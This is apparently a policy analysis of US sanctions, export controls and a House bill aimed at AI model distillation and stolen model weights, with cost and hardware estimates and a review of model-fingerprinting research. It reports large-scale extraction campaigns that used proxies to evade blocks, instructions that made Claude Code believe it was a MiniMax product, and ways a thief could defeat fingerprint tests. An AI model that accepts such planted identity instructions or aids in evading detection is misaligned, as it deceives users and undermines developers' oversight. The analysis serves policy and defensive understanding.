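Bessent made his threat on July 21, days after the release. He told Fox Business that the government would examine prominent Chinese models for stolen intellectual property, and that "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft" (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). He also said the administration supported open-source models. Other officials had just distanced themselves from a report that the government was considering a complete ban on Chinese ones.

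The next day Kratsios named Moonshot, saying it had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3 using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had trained models on GB300 servers, which contain some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and had either bought the servers recently or used them through Thailand. Kratsios did not explain how the government knew about the distillation, and Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment before publication.

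The accusation about the servers may be easier to turn into a legal case. Even before BIS's November rule, suppliers needed a licence to send such chips "to or for" a Chinese company abroad, whereas Fable's answers probably needed no export licence.

### The joint advisory and China's reply

On September 8 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a much longer list of accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew.

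According to the advisory, the companies' developers shared premium subscriptions and sent requests through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". If an American company blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. MiniMax gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instructions meant to convince the agent that it was a MiniMax product.

Some details in the advisory are careless. It dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the American models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. Copying for later versions of V3 might explain why those models are listed, but the agencies' dates would still be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for others to use and adapt. These problems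 don't disprove the main accusation, but a government would need a more careful record to impose sanctions on this basis.

The agencies' three main recommendations were for American AI companies and did not include sanctions. The agencies advised the companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers those accounts received. Altering the answers could make distillation less useful without any help from foreign governments, but legitimate customers whom a company wrongly suspected would also get worse answers.

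China's Ministry of Commerce replied on September 9 that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. China's April 2026 regulations gave it the means to take such countermeasures.

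### How distillation differs from stealing weights

Investigators who obtain a copy of a suspect model can compare its weights with Claude's. If the model was made from stolen Claude weights, most of them will still be close to the originals after some fine-tuning. A distilled model has different weights and often a different design, so investigators have to look for indirect evidence even when they have a copy.

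One kind of evidence is traces of the American model in the new model's answers. Fedasiuk (2026) reports in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. These traces can be innocent, because a developer that trains on web pages will pick up some of the text that people have generated with Claude and ChatGPT. Account records are better evidence because they can show who sent millions of coordinated questions and when, but the company that holds them is also the one making the accusation.

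The law is also less clear on distillation than on the theft of weights. Copying weights from a laboratory's servers is probably both a computer crime and trade secret theft. A distiller collects answers that the developer offers to customers, so the case against distillers rests mostly on false accounts, evasion of location limits and breaches of the terms of service. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank, considers existing computer fraud and trade secret laws probably too weak to stop coordinated campaigns on this scale.

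Sanctions officials would face the same difficulty. Executive Order 13694 and PAIPA, the 2022 trade secrets law, both require a theft or misappropriation, so OFAC would have to argue that collecting millions of a model's answers qualifies. That argument would be strongest against a company that had lied about its identity and location, and weakest against one that had used a paid account in its own name. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* nevertheless recommends considering PAIPA and the Entity List against distillers.

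The difference matters most for a host. A data center running stolen Claude weights has Anthropic's file on its servers, whereas one running K3 has a file that Moonshot made and published. Even if Moonshot obtained Fable's answers by fraud, K3 is not a copy of Fable, and BIS would have little basis under General Prohibition 10 for acting against the host. If Moonshot trained K3 on illegally exported chips, the prohibition would cover those chips but apparently not the model.

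### The House bill on model theft

H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, would make distillation without the owner's permission a ground for sanctions. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced it on April 15. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it with amendments, 43 to 0, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

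The U.S. House of Representatives bill *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) covers "model extraction attacks", in which someone queries a closed American model to extract its capabilities without authorisation, in order to replicate, train or improve another model. The querying must also get around the owner's access controls or location limits, use fraudulent credentials, or breach terms that specifically forbid using the model's answers this way. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of the queries.

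The government could list developers based in China or Russia, companies they control, and any other foreign company that carried out such an attack. A French start-up could therefore be listed without any Chinese connection.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to identify the attackers. It would publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The first draft gave this job to the State Department, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026) gave it to Commerce. A committee of agencies would then have to vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, but the text seems to require this only for attacks that happen after Commerce finishes its first assessment. The requirement therefore might not cover Moonshot's alleged use of Fable.

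The president could also block attackers' property under IEEPA, including for earlier attacks. Anyone who violated the blocking sanctions would face IEEPA's usual penalties. But blocking is optional (the bill uses "may"), so the president could leave every name on the public list without imposing any sanctions. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to affect very few additional people and companies.

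Despite its title, the bill might not cover the theft of weights. Its definition of an attack refers to querying, and a hacker can copy a file from a laboratory's server without querying the model. The bill also doesn't mention companies that host copied models, so a Malaysian data center would not violate it merely by running K3, or even a stolen copy of Claude.

The bill does cover some resellers, which it calls "fraudulent account network providers". These are foreign companies that knowingly provide accounts to customers whom the developer's location rules exclude. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. Such resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and forward customers' requests through accounts registered abroad.

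The treatment of resellers outside China is less certain. An independent company in Singapore that sold accounts to Chinese laboratories could face a vote on adding it to the Entity List. But the blocking power applies only to "entities of concern", and a reseller that had no Chinese owner and trained no models might not be one. Listing the Beijing tenants would probably achieve little, because they are already banned as customers, get their accounts by deception, and have no dollar business to lose.

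The strongest criticism of the bill is that it uses terms of service, which a developer writes itself and can change whenever it likes. Suppose the French start-up pays for Claude in its own name and uses 5,000 answers to train a small customer service model. If Anthropic's terms forbid this, the start-up meets the bill's definition, though it has lied to nobody. The bill would allow US officials to sanction it, although they would be unlikely to do so.

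Critics want the bill's definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). They also object that the government could publicly name companies based on little more than an AI developer's claims, and they want it to publish a summary of the evidence for each case. Both changes would improve the bill. A definition that requires fraud would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic and the three agencies described, and a published summary would let companies respond to the evidence against them.

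In June, Huizenga proposed adding the text to a larger bill, apparently the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026), and it does not seem to have become law by December 5.

### Companies that already run Kimi K3

Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy chips but would not stop anyone from using K3. If OFAC blocked Moonshot, that could affect K3's users too.

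K3's weights would take up about 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so a company would need at least 35 H100 chips to hold them. Many data centers have that many, and a company can run the model without an account with Moonshot. How blocking would affect a host depends on where the host is and whether it still deals with Moonshot.

| Host of K3 | Likely effect if OFAC blocked Moonshot |
|---|---|
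| American cloud company that pays Moonshot for support or a share of revenue | Must stop the payments and the support |
| American company running a free copy | Unsettled |
| Malaysian company that pays Moonshot in yuan | Breaks no US prohibition, but risks sanctions for material support |
| Malaysian company running a free copy | Probably no effect |

The American company with a free copy would have to determine whether Moonshot still had an interest in it, such as copyright or rights under the licence. OFAC interprets property interests broadly, but a federal appeals court limited that interpretation in November 2024, in a case about OFAC's blocking of Tornado Cash, a service for disguising cryptocurrency transfers. The court ruled that some of its programs were not property because nobody could own, control or change them. The ruling helps the American company somewhat, although Moonshot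 has a better claim to own K3 than anyone had to those programs.

Sanctions under IEEPA also exempt existing "informational materials", such as books and films. A Harvard Law Review essay about a US order restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's models compares this exemption to the one for published software in export law. A company running K3 could try to use the exemption, but it is unclear whether model weights qualify.

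Large cloud companies would probably remove K3 without waiting for a court ruling, much as large banks dropped lawful Russian customers in 2024. An American website that distributes models would probably have to close Moonshot's account and might also take down the files. Developers in third countries could then lose access to K3 on the clouds they normally use, even though running it would still be legal in their countries.

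Anyone who had already downloaded K3 could keep running it offline and share copies. Even if OFAC had the power to order Americans to delete their copies, it has no list of who has one. Companies that kept using K3 might lose Moonshot's updates and support, which would matter more as newer models appeared. Sanctions could therefore do more to limit the spread of Moonshot's next model than to remove K3 from circulation.

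### The argument over sanctions

Supporters of sanctions say that distillation lets China avoid the chip controls. A developer that copies some of an American model's abilities needs fewer advanced chips than one that develops them independently. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports H.R. 8283, calls this a loophole. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reported that the growing use of distillation could undercut the controls. Supporters also worry that a distilled model might keep the original's dangerous abilities but lose its safeguards. Once a Chinese company publishes the weights, the American developer cannot add those safeguards back.

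Opponents point out that nearly every AI company distils models, often its own. Johnson adds that American developers trained their models on other people's work, mostly without permission, which makes their complaint about copying awkward. Many American businesses want cheap Chinese models. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in July that they should "absolutely" use the ones that beat American competitors on price. The investor Bill Gurley argued that licensing and containing open models would conflict with free-market principles.

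Fedasiuk proposes a compromise in which the United States would sanction industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He also thinks existing law is sufficient, which may be too optimistic because that law barely covers answers a customer has paid for. But fraud is the right thing to punish, because officials can prove it from account records without working out how much a Chinese model derives from an American one.

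Even those who favour sanctions disagree about how much Chinese companies rely on distillation. The three agencies called it the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Fedasiuk thinks it explains less of their progress. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in how DeepSeek trained it, and notes that Moonshot developed its own method for running groups of AI agents. He thinks stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

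Computing power also seems to matter a great deal to Moonshot. The company usually releases a major model every six months, but in November it expected the gap to stretch to 12 months or more if it lost all access to chips overseas, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). BIS's new rule on data centers could therefore hurt Moonshot more than a sanctions listing, especially if most of its customers pay in yuan.

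Z.AI's history also gives little reason to expect much from the Entity List. BIS listed the company under its earlier name, Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. According to the joint advisory, Z.AI had still distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026.

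## A stolen model in a foreign data center, with the cases compared

The table compares the ten cases. A bottleneck is something the target needed and could not easily get elsewhere. Visibility is a rough judgment of how easily US officials could notice the forbidden conduct.

| Case | Tool | Bottleneck | Visibility | Speed of compliance | How the target adapted | Other governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
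| BNP Paribas | Penalties for dollar payments | Clearing in New York | Medium, because BNP removed names | Years | Intermediary banks | France objected to the size of the penalty |
| Iran | Threat to banks' US accounts | Banks, European tanker insurance | High at first | Months | Sales to China in yuan | EU helped in 2012, resisted in 2018 |
| Russia | Threat to banks' US accounts | Banks | Medium | Months for large banks | Small banks, netting, higher prices | EU later penalised foreign banks too |
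| Kunlun and the refineries | Account closure, blocking | Payments and credit | Medium, because sellers relabel oil | Six years for Kunlun | Yuan payments, ownership changes | China forbade compliance in 2026 |
| Nord Stream 2 | Threat to block contractors | Pipe-laying ships | High | One day | Slower Russian ships | Germany objected, then stopped the pipeline itself |
| Huawei | FDPR | Advanced chip factories | Medium | Same day for new orders | Chinese-made chips after three years | Taiwan did not resist |
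| Model weights | Licence requirement | None, since files are easy to copy | Very low | Never enforced | No need | Allies protested |
| November 2026 rule | Licences for AI chips | Advanced AI chips | High for buildings, low for tenants | First deadline in February 2027 | Could split rentals among hosts | Malaysia accepts part of it |
| Hosting companies | Blocking | Bank accounts, web addresses | Medium | Under two weeks for the Italian collective | New company names | Britain, Australia and Dutch police helped |
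| Distillation | Threat of sanctions | Accounts with US developers | Low without account records | No sign of it yet | Proxies and false accounts | China threatened countermeasures |

Companies complied fastest when they had valuable business in the United States and the target had no other supplier, as with Allseas and TSMC. Kunlun and Media Land had little American business to lose, and continued the same activities after the United States sanctioned them.

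Each disruption lasted until the target replaced what it had lost, which took Aeza less than three weeks, Gazprom about a year and Huawei almost three years. A thief can copy model weights in an afternoon, so only the chips would take long to replace.

Allied protests seldom changed companies' behavior unless governments also gave orders, as they did in 1982. Such protests had more influence on US policy in 2025, when BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule amid complaints from industry and allies, as Morrison Foerster notes.

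### The hardware a thief would need

A model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits, or one byte, per weight. Developers can round the weights to 4 bits to run the model, which halves its size to 500 gigabytes, usually with a small loss of quality.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 models have one trillion weights, which would take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up about 595 gigabytes, according to Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips. The extra 95 gigabytes are probably parts that Moonshot did not round to 4 bits. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves little room for the working memory that each conversation needs, so Hyperstack suggests them only for a quick test.

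The *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* lists eight H200s, with 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, as the smallest setup for running the model on very long documents. Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, has published instructions for running Kimi K2.5 on one such server in *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*.

A popular service needs far more chips. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) covers one day in February 2025, when DeepSeek's two main models ran on an average of 1,814 H800 chips and a maximum of 2,224. The models produced 168 billion tokens that day, which would be enough to give 16.8 million people 10,000 tokens each, or about 7,500 words.

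The H200 and H800 have about the same TPP as the H100, so the BIS threshold allows about 760 of any of them.

| Setup | Chips | TPP, millions | Share of BIS threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of a trillion-weight model | 8 | 0.13 | 1% |
| Largest cluster below the threshold | About 760 | 12 | 100% |
| DeepSeek's service, average | 1,814 | 28.7 | 240% |
| DeepSeek's service, peak | 2,224 | 35.1 | 290% |

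With DeepSeek's efficiency, 760 chips could serve 5.7 million of these users (16.8 million × 760 ÷ 2,224). A thief could therefore run quite a large business without crossing the threshold. Programming agents would use up the chips' capacity much faster. If each needed 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary user, the same chips would support about 57,000.

The number of chips needed is also falling. DeepSeek's chips each averaged about 1,070 output tokens a second. vLLM, a free program for running models, has since reached about 2,200 per H200 chip with a DeepSeek model, although under test conditions.

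A closed American model might be slower. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its weights for each token, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, while the developers of closed models rarely publish this number. The thief would also need software that fits the model's design, which may be secret. Good software can greatly improve performance. DeepSeek V4's performance improved a hundredfold within 26 days, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). A thief who took the weights without the developer's own code might have to repeat much of this work.

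### A US cloud company's foreign region

Suppose a thief steals a closed model of this size and sets up a front company, which is on no US list, to rent a server for it. Renting in an American cloud company's data center in São Paulo would be risky for the thief, because the developer could complain to the cloud company, ask an American court for an order, or urge OFAC to block the front company.

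Renting out eight chips at $2 an hour each, the price DeepSeek assumed in its overview, brings in about $140,000 a year. A large cloud company would not risk prosecution for that, and would probably close the account within days of receiving good evidence. A Brazilian judge could order the cloud company to restore the service, as Nayara asked a court in Delhi to do, but the front company would have to explain in court where it got the model.

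### An independent operator in Malaysia or the Gulf

Now suppose the front company rents the eight chips from a Malaysian operator that owns 10,000 Nvidia chips and has borrowed $300 million in dollars to buy them. The November 2026 restriction on serving Chinese companies would not apply, because eight chips are far below the threshold. But BIS could refuse to license the operator's next chips, and OFAC could threaten to block the operator itself under Executive Order 13694 for supporting the theft.

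The front company provides 0.08% of the operator's revenue. If all customers are equally profitable, the operator should drop the front company once it sees more than a 0.08% chance that keeping it would lose the whole business. A written warning from the US government would surely raise the chance above that, so the operator would probably comply.

The answer is less certain if the front company rents 2,000 chips to serve the public. It would provide a fifth of the operator's revenue, and the operator might keep it as a customer unless the chance of losing everything exceeded 20%. US officials would notice a customer of that size more easily, but the operator would have more reason to protect it.

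The penalty would determine how quickly the operator got into trouble. If OFAC blocked it, American lenders would have to stop dealing with it and many foreign banks would do the same, so it might default on the loan even with money in its account. Little public data exists on how much overseas data centers borrow in dollars.

A cutoff from new chips would work more slowly, because the data center's existing servers would keep running. The export rules also cover related software, but installed programs would keep working without updates. The operator would miss security fixes and might have trouble running newer models efficiently.

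Operators in the Gulf depend on the United States at least as much. The November rule restored earlier chip licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) describes a plan for the Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The law firm Perkins Coie estimated that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries about 50,000 in total, at least initially. An Emirati operator that protected a thief could endanger a national project, so its government would probably make it comply.

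Carrying out the threat would also have drawbacks for the United States. Egan warns that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival suppliers, and notes that even close allies have called for computing power from outside the United States.

### A Chinese-owned site with Chinese chips

A Chinese state company running a data center in Laos on Huawei's Ascend chips would have much less to fear. BIS could put the data center on the Entity List or cite its warning about using Ascend chips, and OFAC could block it. But if the data center had no American suppliers, customers or bank accounts, these measures wouldn't cut off anything it needed. The company would probably refuse to comply, especially if China's commerce ministry ordered it not to.

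Chinese chips can already run very large models. vLLM's guide *Kimi K2.5* gives instructions for running the trillion-weight model of that name on one or more servers with Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on Huawei, Nvidia and AMD chips.

It is harder to say how quickly China can make enough of its own chips. Egan reports that China's state chip fund has committed close to $100 billion, but wrote in July 2025 that China "could eventually create" an independent supply chain. Moonshot expected its releases to slow down without overseas chips, which suggests that domestic supply was still short in November 2026. A shortage would matter to a thief who wanted to serve millions of people, but would hardly affect a research group that needed one server.

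The United States would have a better chance of putting pressure on the site's owner, as it probably did with Kunlun, or on the government of Laos. Laos could cut off the site's electricity, but it would have to weigh American goodwill against its relationship with China.

### A small private cluster

The thief could also buy a server with eight H200s and keep it in a rented office. The server would draw roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as a few kitchen ovens. BIS's guidance on suspicious customers advises exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, which is a thousand times as much.

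OFAC could block the owner, and General Prohibition 10 would apply if the owner knew the chips were smuggled. But if the owner is the thief, there is no independent host to persuade and no loan or future chip order to threaten, so the owner would lose little from a sanctions listing and would probably ignore it. A university laboratory that had lent the thief a server without knowing about the theft would have more to lose, because it needs American software, journals and research partners.

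In practice, US officials would probably never send either of them a warning, because they would not know that the server existed.

### How investigators could recognise the model

Releasing a model anonymously does not attract much suspicion by itself. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes a free model called Ox Alpha that appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in August 2026 without its developer's name.

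If a service is open to the public, investigators can buy an account and test it. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models everyday questions such as "Name a poet" and counted how often each model gave each answer. To identify an unknown model, Parikh calculated which of the 94 was most likely to have produced its answers. With 40 one-word answers, this method picked the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance.

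Parikh then checked 96 services on OpenRouter for $7.20 in total. Answers from 92 of them matched the model the seller claimed to offer. One seller was offering Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

Hidden instructions make the test less accurate. When Parikh told models to act as "Ava, a friendly assistant", accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points, although asking more questions recovered much of the loss. A thief could go further by retraining the model.

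*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a test for identifying altered models. It uses multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way, because a model derived from it tends to repeat the same mistakes. In one comparison, a fine-tuned version matched the original on 39 of 40 such questions, while an unrelated model matched it on only 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the test recognised 87.8% of related models when set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated ones.

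These results assume that the host is not trying to evade the test. A careful thief might recognise the questions and answer them differently.

A service that gives Claude's answers may have no copy of Claude and could instead be forwarding its customers' questions to Anthropic through a fraudulent account. Anthropic could check by sending the service a unique sentence and searching its records for it. If neither Anthropic nor the cloud companies that resell Claude had received the sentence, the service would be more likely to be running a stolen copy.

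An unofficial reseller's advertising does not reliably show which model it runs. *KBF* (2026) tested 28 resellers' services with obscure factual questions and found that 7 did not match the model they claimed to offer. Most of the mismatches involved expensive Claude models. So a website that offers cheap access to Claude is more likely to be cheating its customers or using false accounts than running stolen weights.

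None of these tests work if the thief keeps the model private. Investigators would then need a report from an employee, intercepted messages, or traces of where the stolen file went. A developer could also give hosts a hash, a short code calculated from the file's exact contents, and ask them to search for a match. But rounding the weights to 4 bits would change the file, so the hash would no longer match.

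If local police seized the server, investigators could compare the models' weights directly. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites results showing that comparing weights is much more reliable than comparing answers. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) calculate a fingerprint from the weights that holds up well after rounding, fine-tuning and the removal of some weights. A thief would have to change the model a great deal to defeat such a comparison, and might damage it.

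### The risk of accusing the wrong host

If stolen models are rare, a test with a 1% false positive rate can still produce mostly false accusations. Suppose investigators use the *Stemma* test on 1,000 services, of which five run a stolen model. They would catch four or five of those (87.8% of 5) but would flag about ten innocent services (1% of 995). About 70% of the accusations would be wrong. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn against using their test alone for enforcement.

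Distillation adds to the problem because a distilled model can sound like the original. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether leading models could name the source of a piece of writing. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the developer of most texts from earlier Kimi models, but attributed nearly every text from Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to Claude. A data center running K3 could therefore appear to be running a stolen copy of Claude.

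In that case, investigators could clear the host by comparing its service with K3's published weights. They could not do this for a Chinese developer's closed model because, as *From Models to Services* (2026) points out, statistical tests need the reference weights to confirm which model a service is running. If the stolen model had never been released, only its developer could run the comparison, and a Malaysian court would have to rely on the accuser's own test.

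Developers could make their accusations more credible. *SELF* notes that many existing fingerprints are open to false claims of ownership. For example, an accuser could look at a suspect model's answers first and then choose questions whose answers happen to match. Depositing the questions with a neutral expert beforehand would prevent this. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that lets investigators cap the rate of false attributions in advance, which most earlier methods could not guarantee.

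The US accusation against Moonshot in July 2026 shows that a government's claim may settle little. AI experts complained that officials had given no justification for it (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Claude Fable 5 had become public only two weeks before K3. His objection is not decisive, because developers can add data late in training, and Anthropic dates Moonshot's campaign against Claude to between May and July. But outsiders could not check either side's account.

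US officials may have better evidence from intelligence sources but be unable to publish it. OFAC can use classified information to justify a listing without showing it to the host. That protects the source, but a Malaysian minister or judge who has not seen the evidence has little reason to act against a local company.
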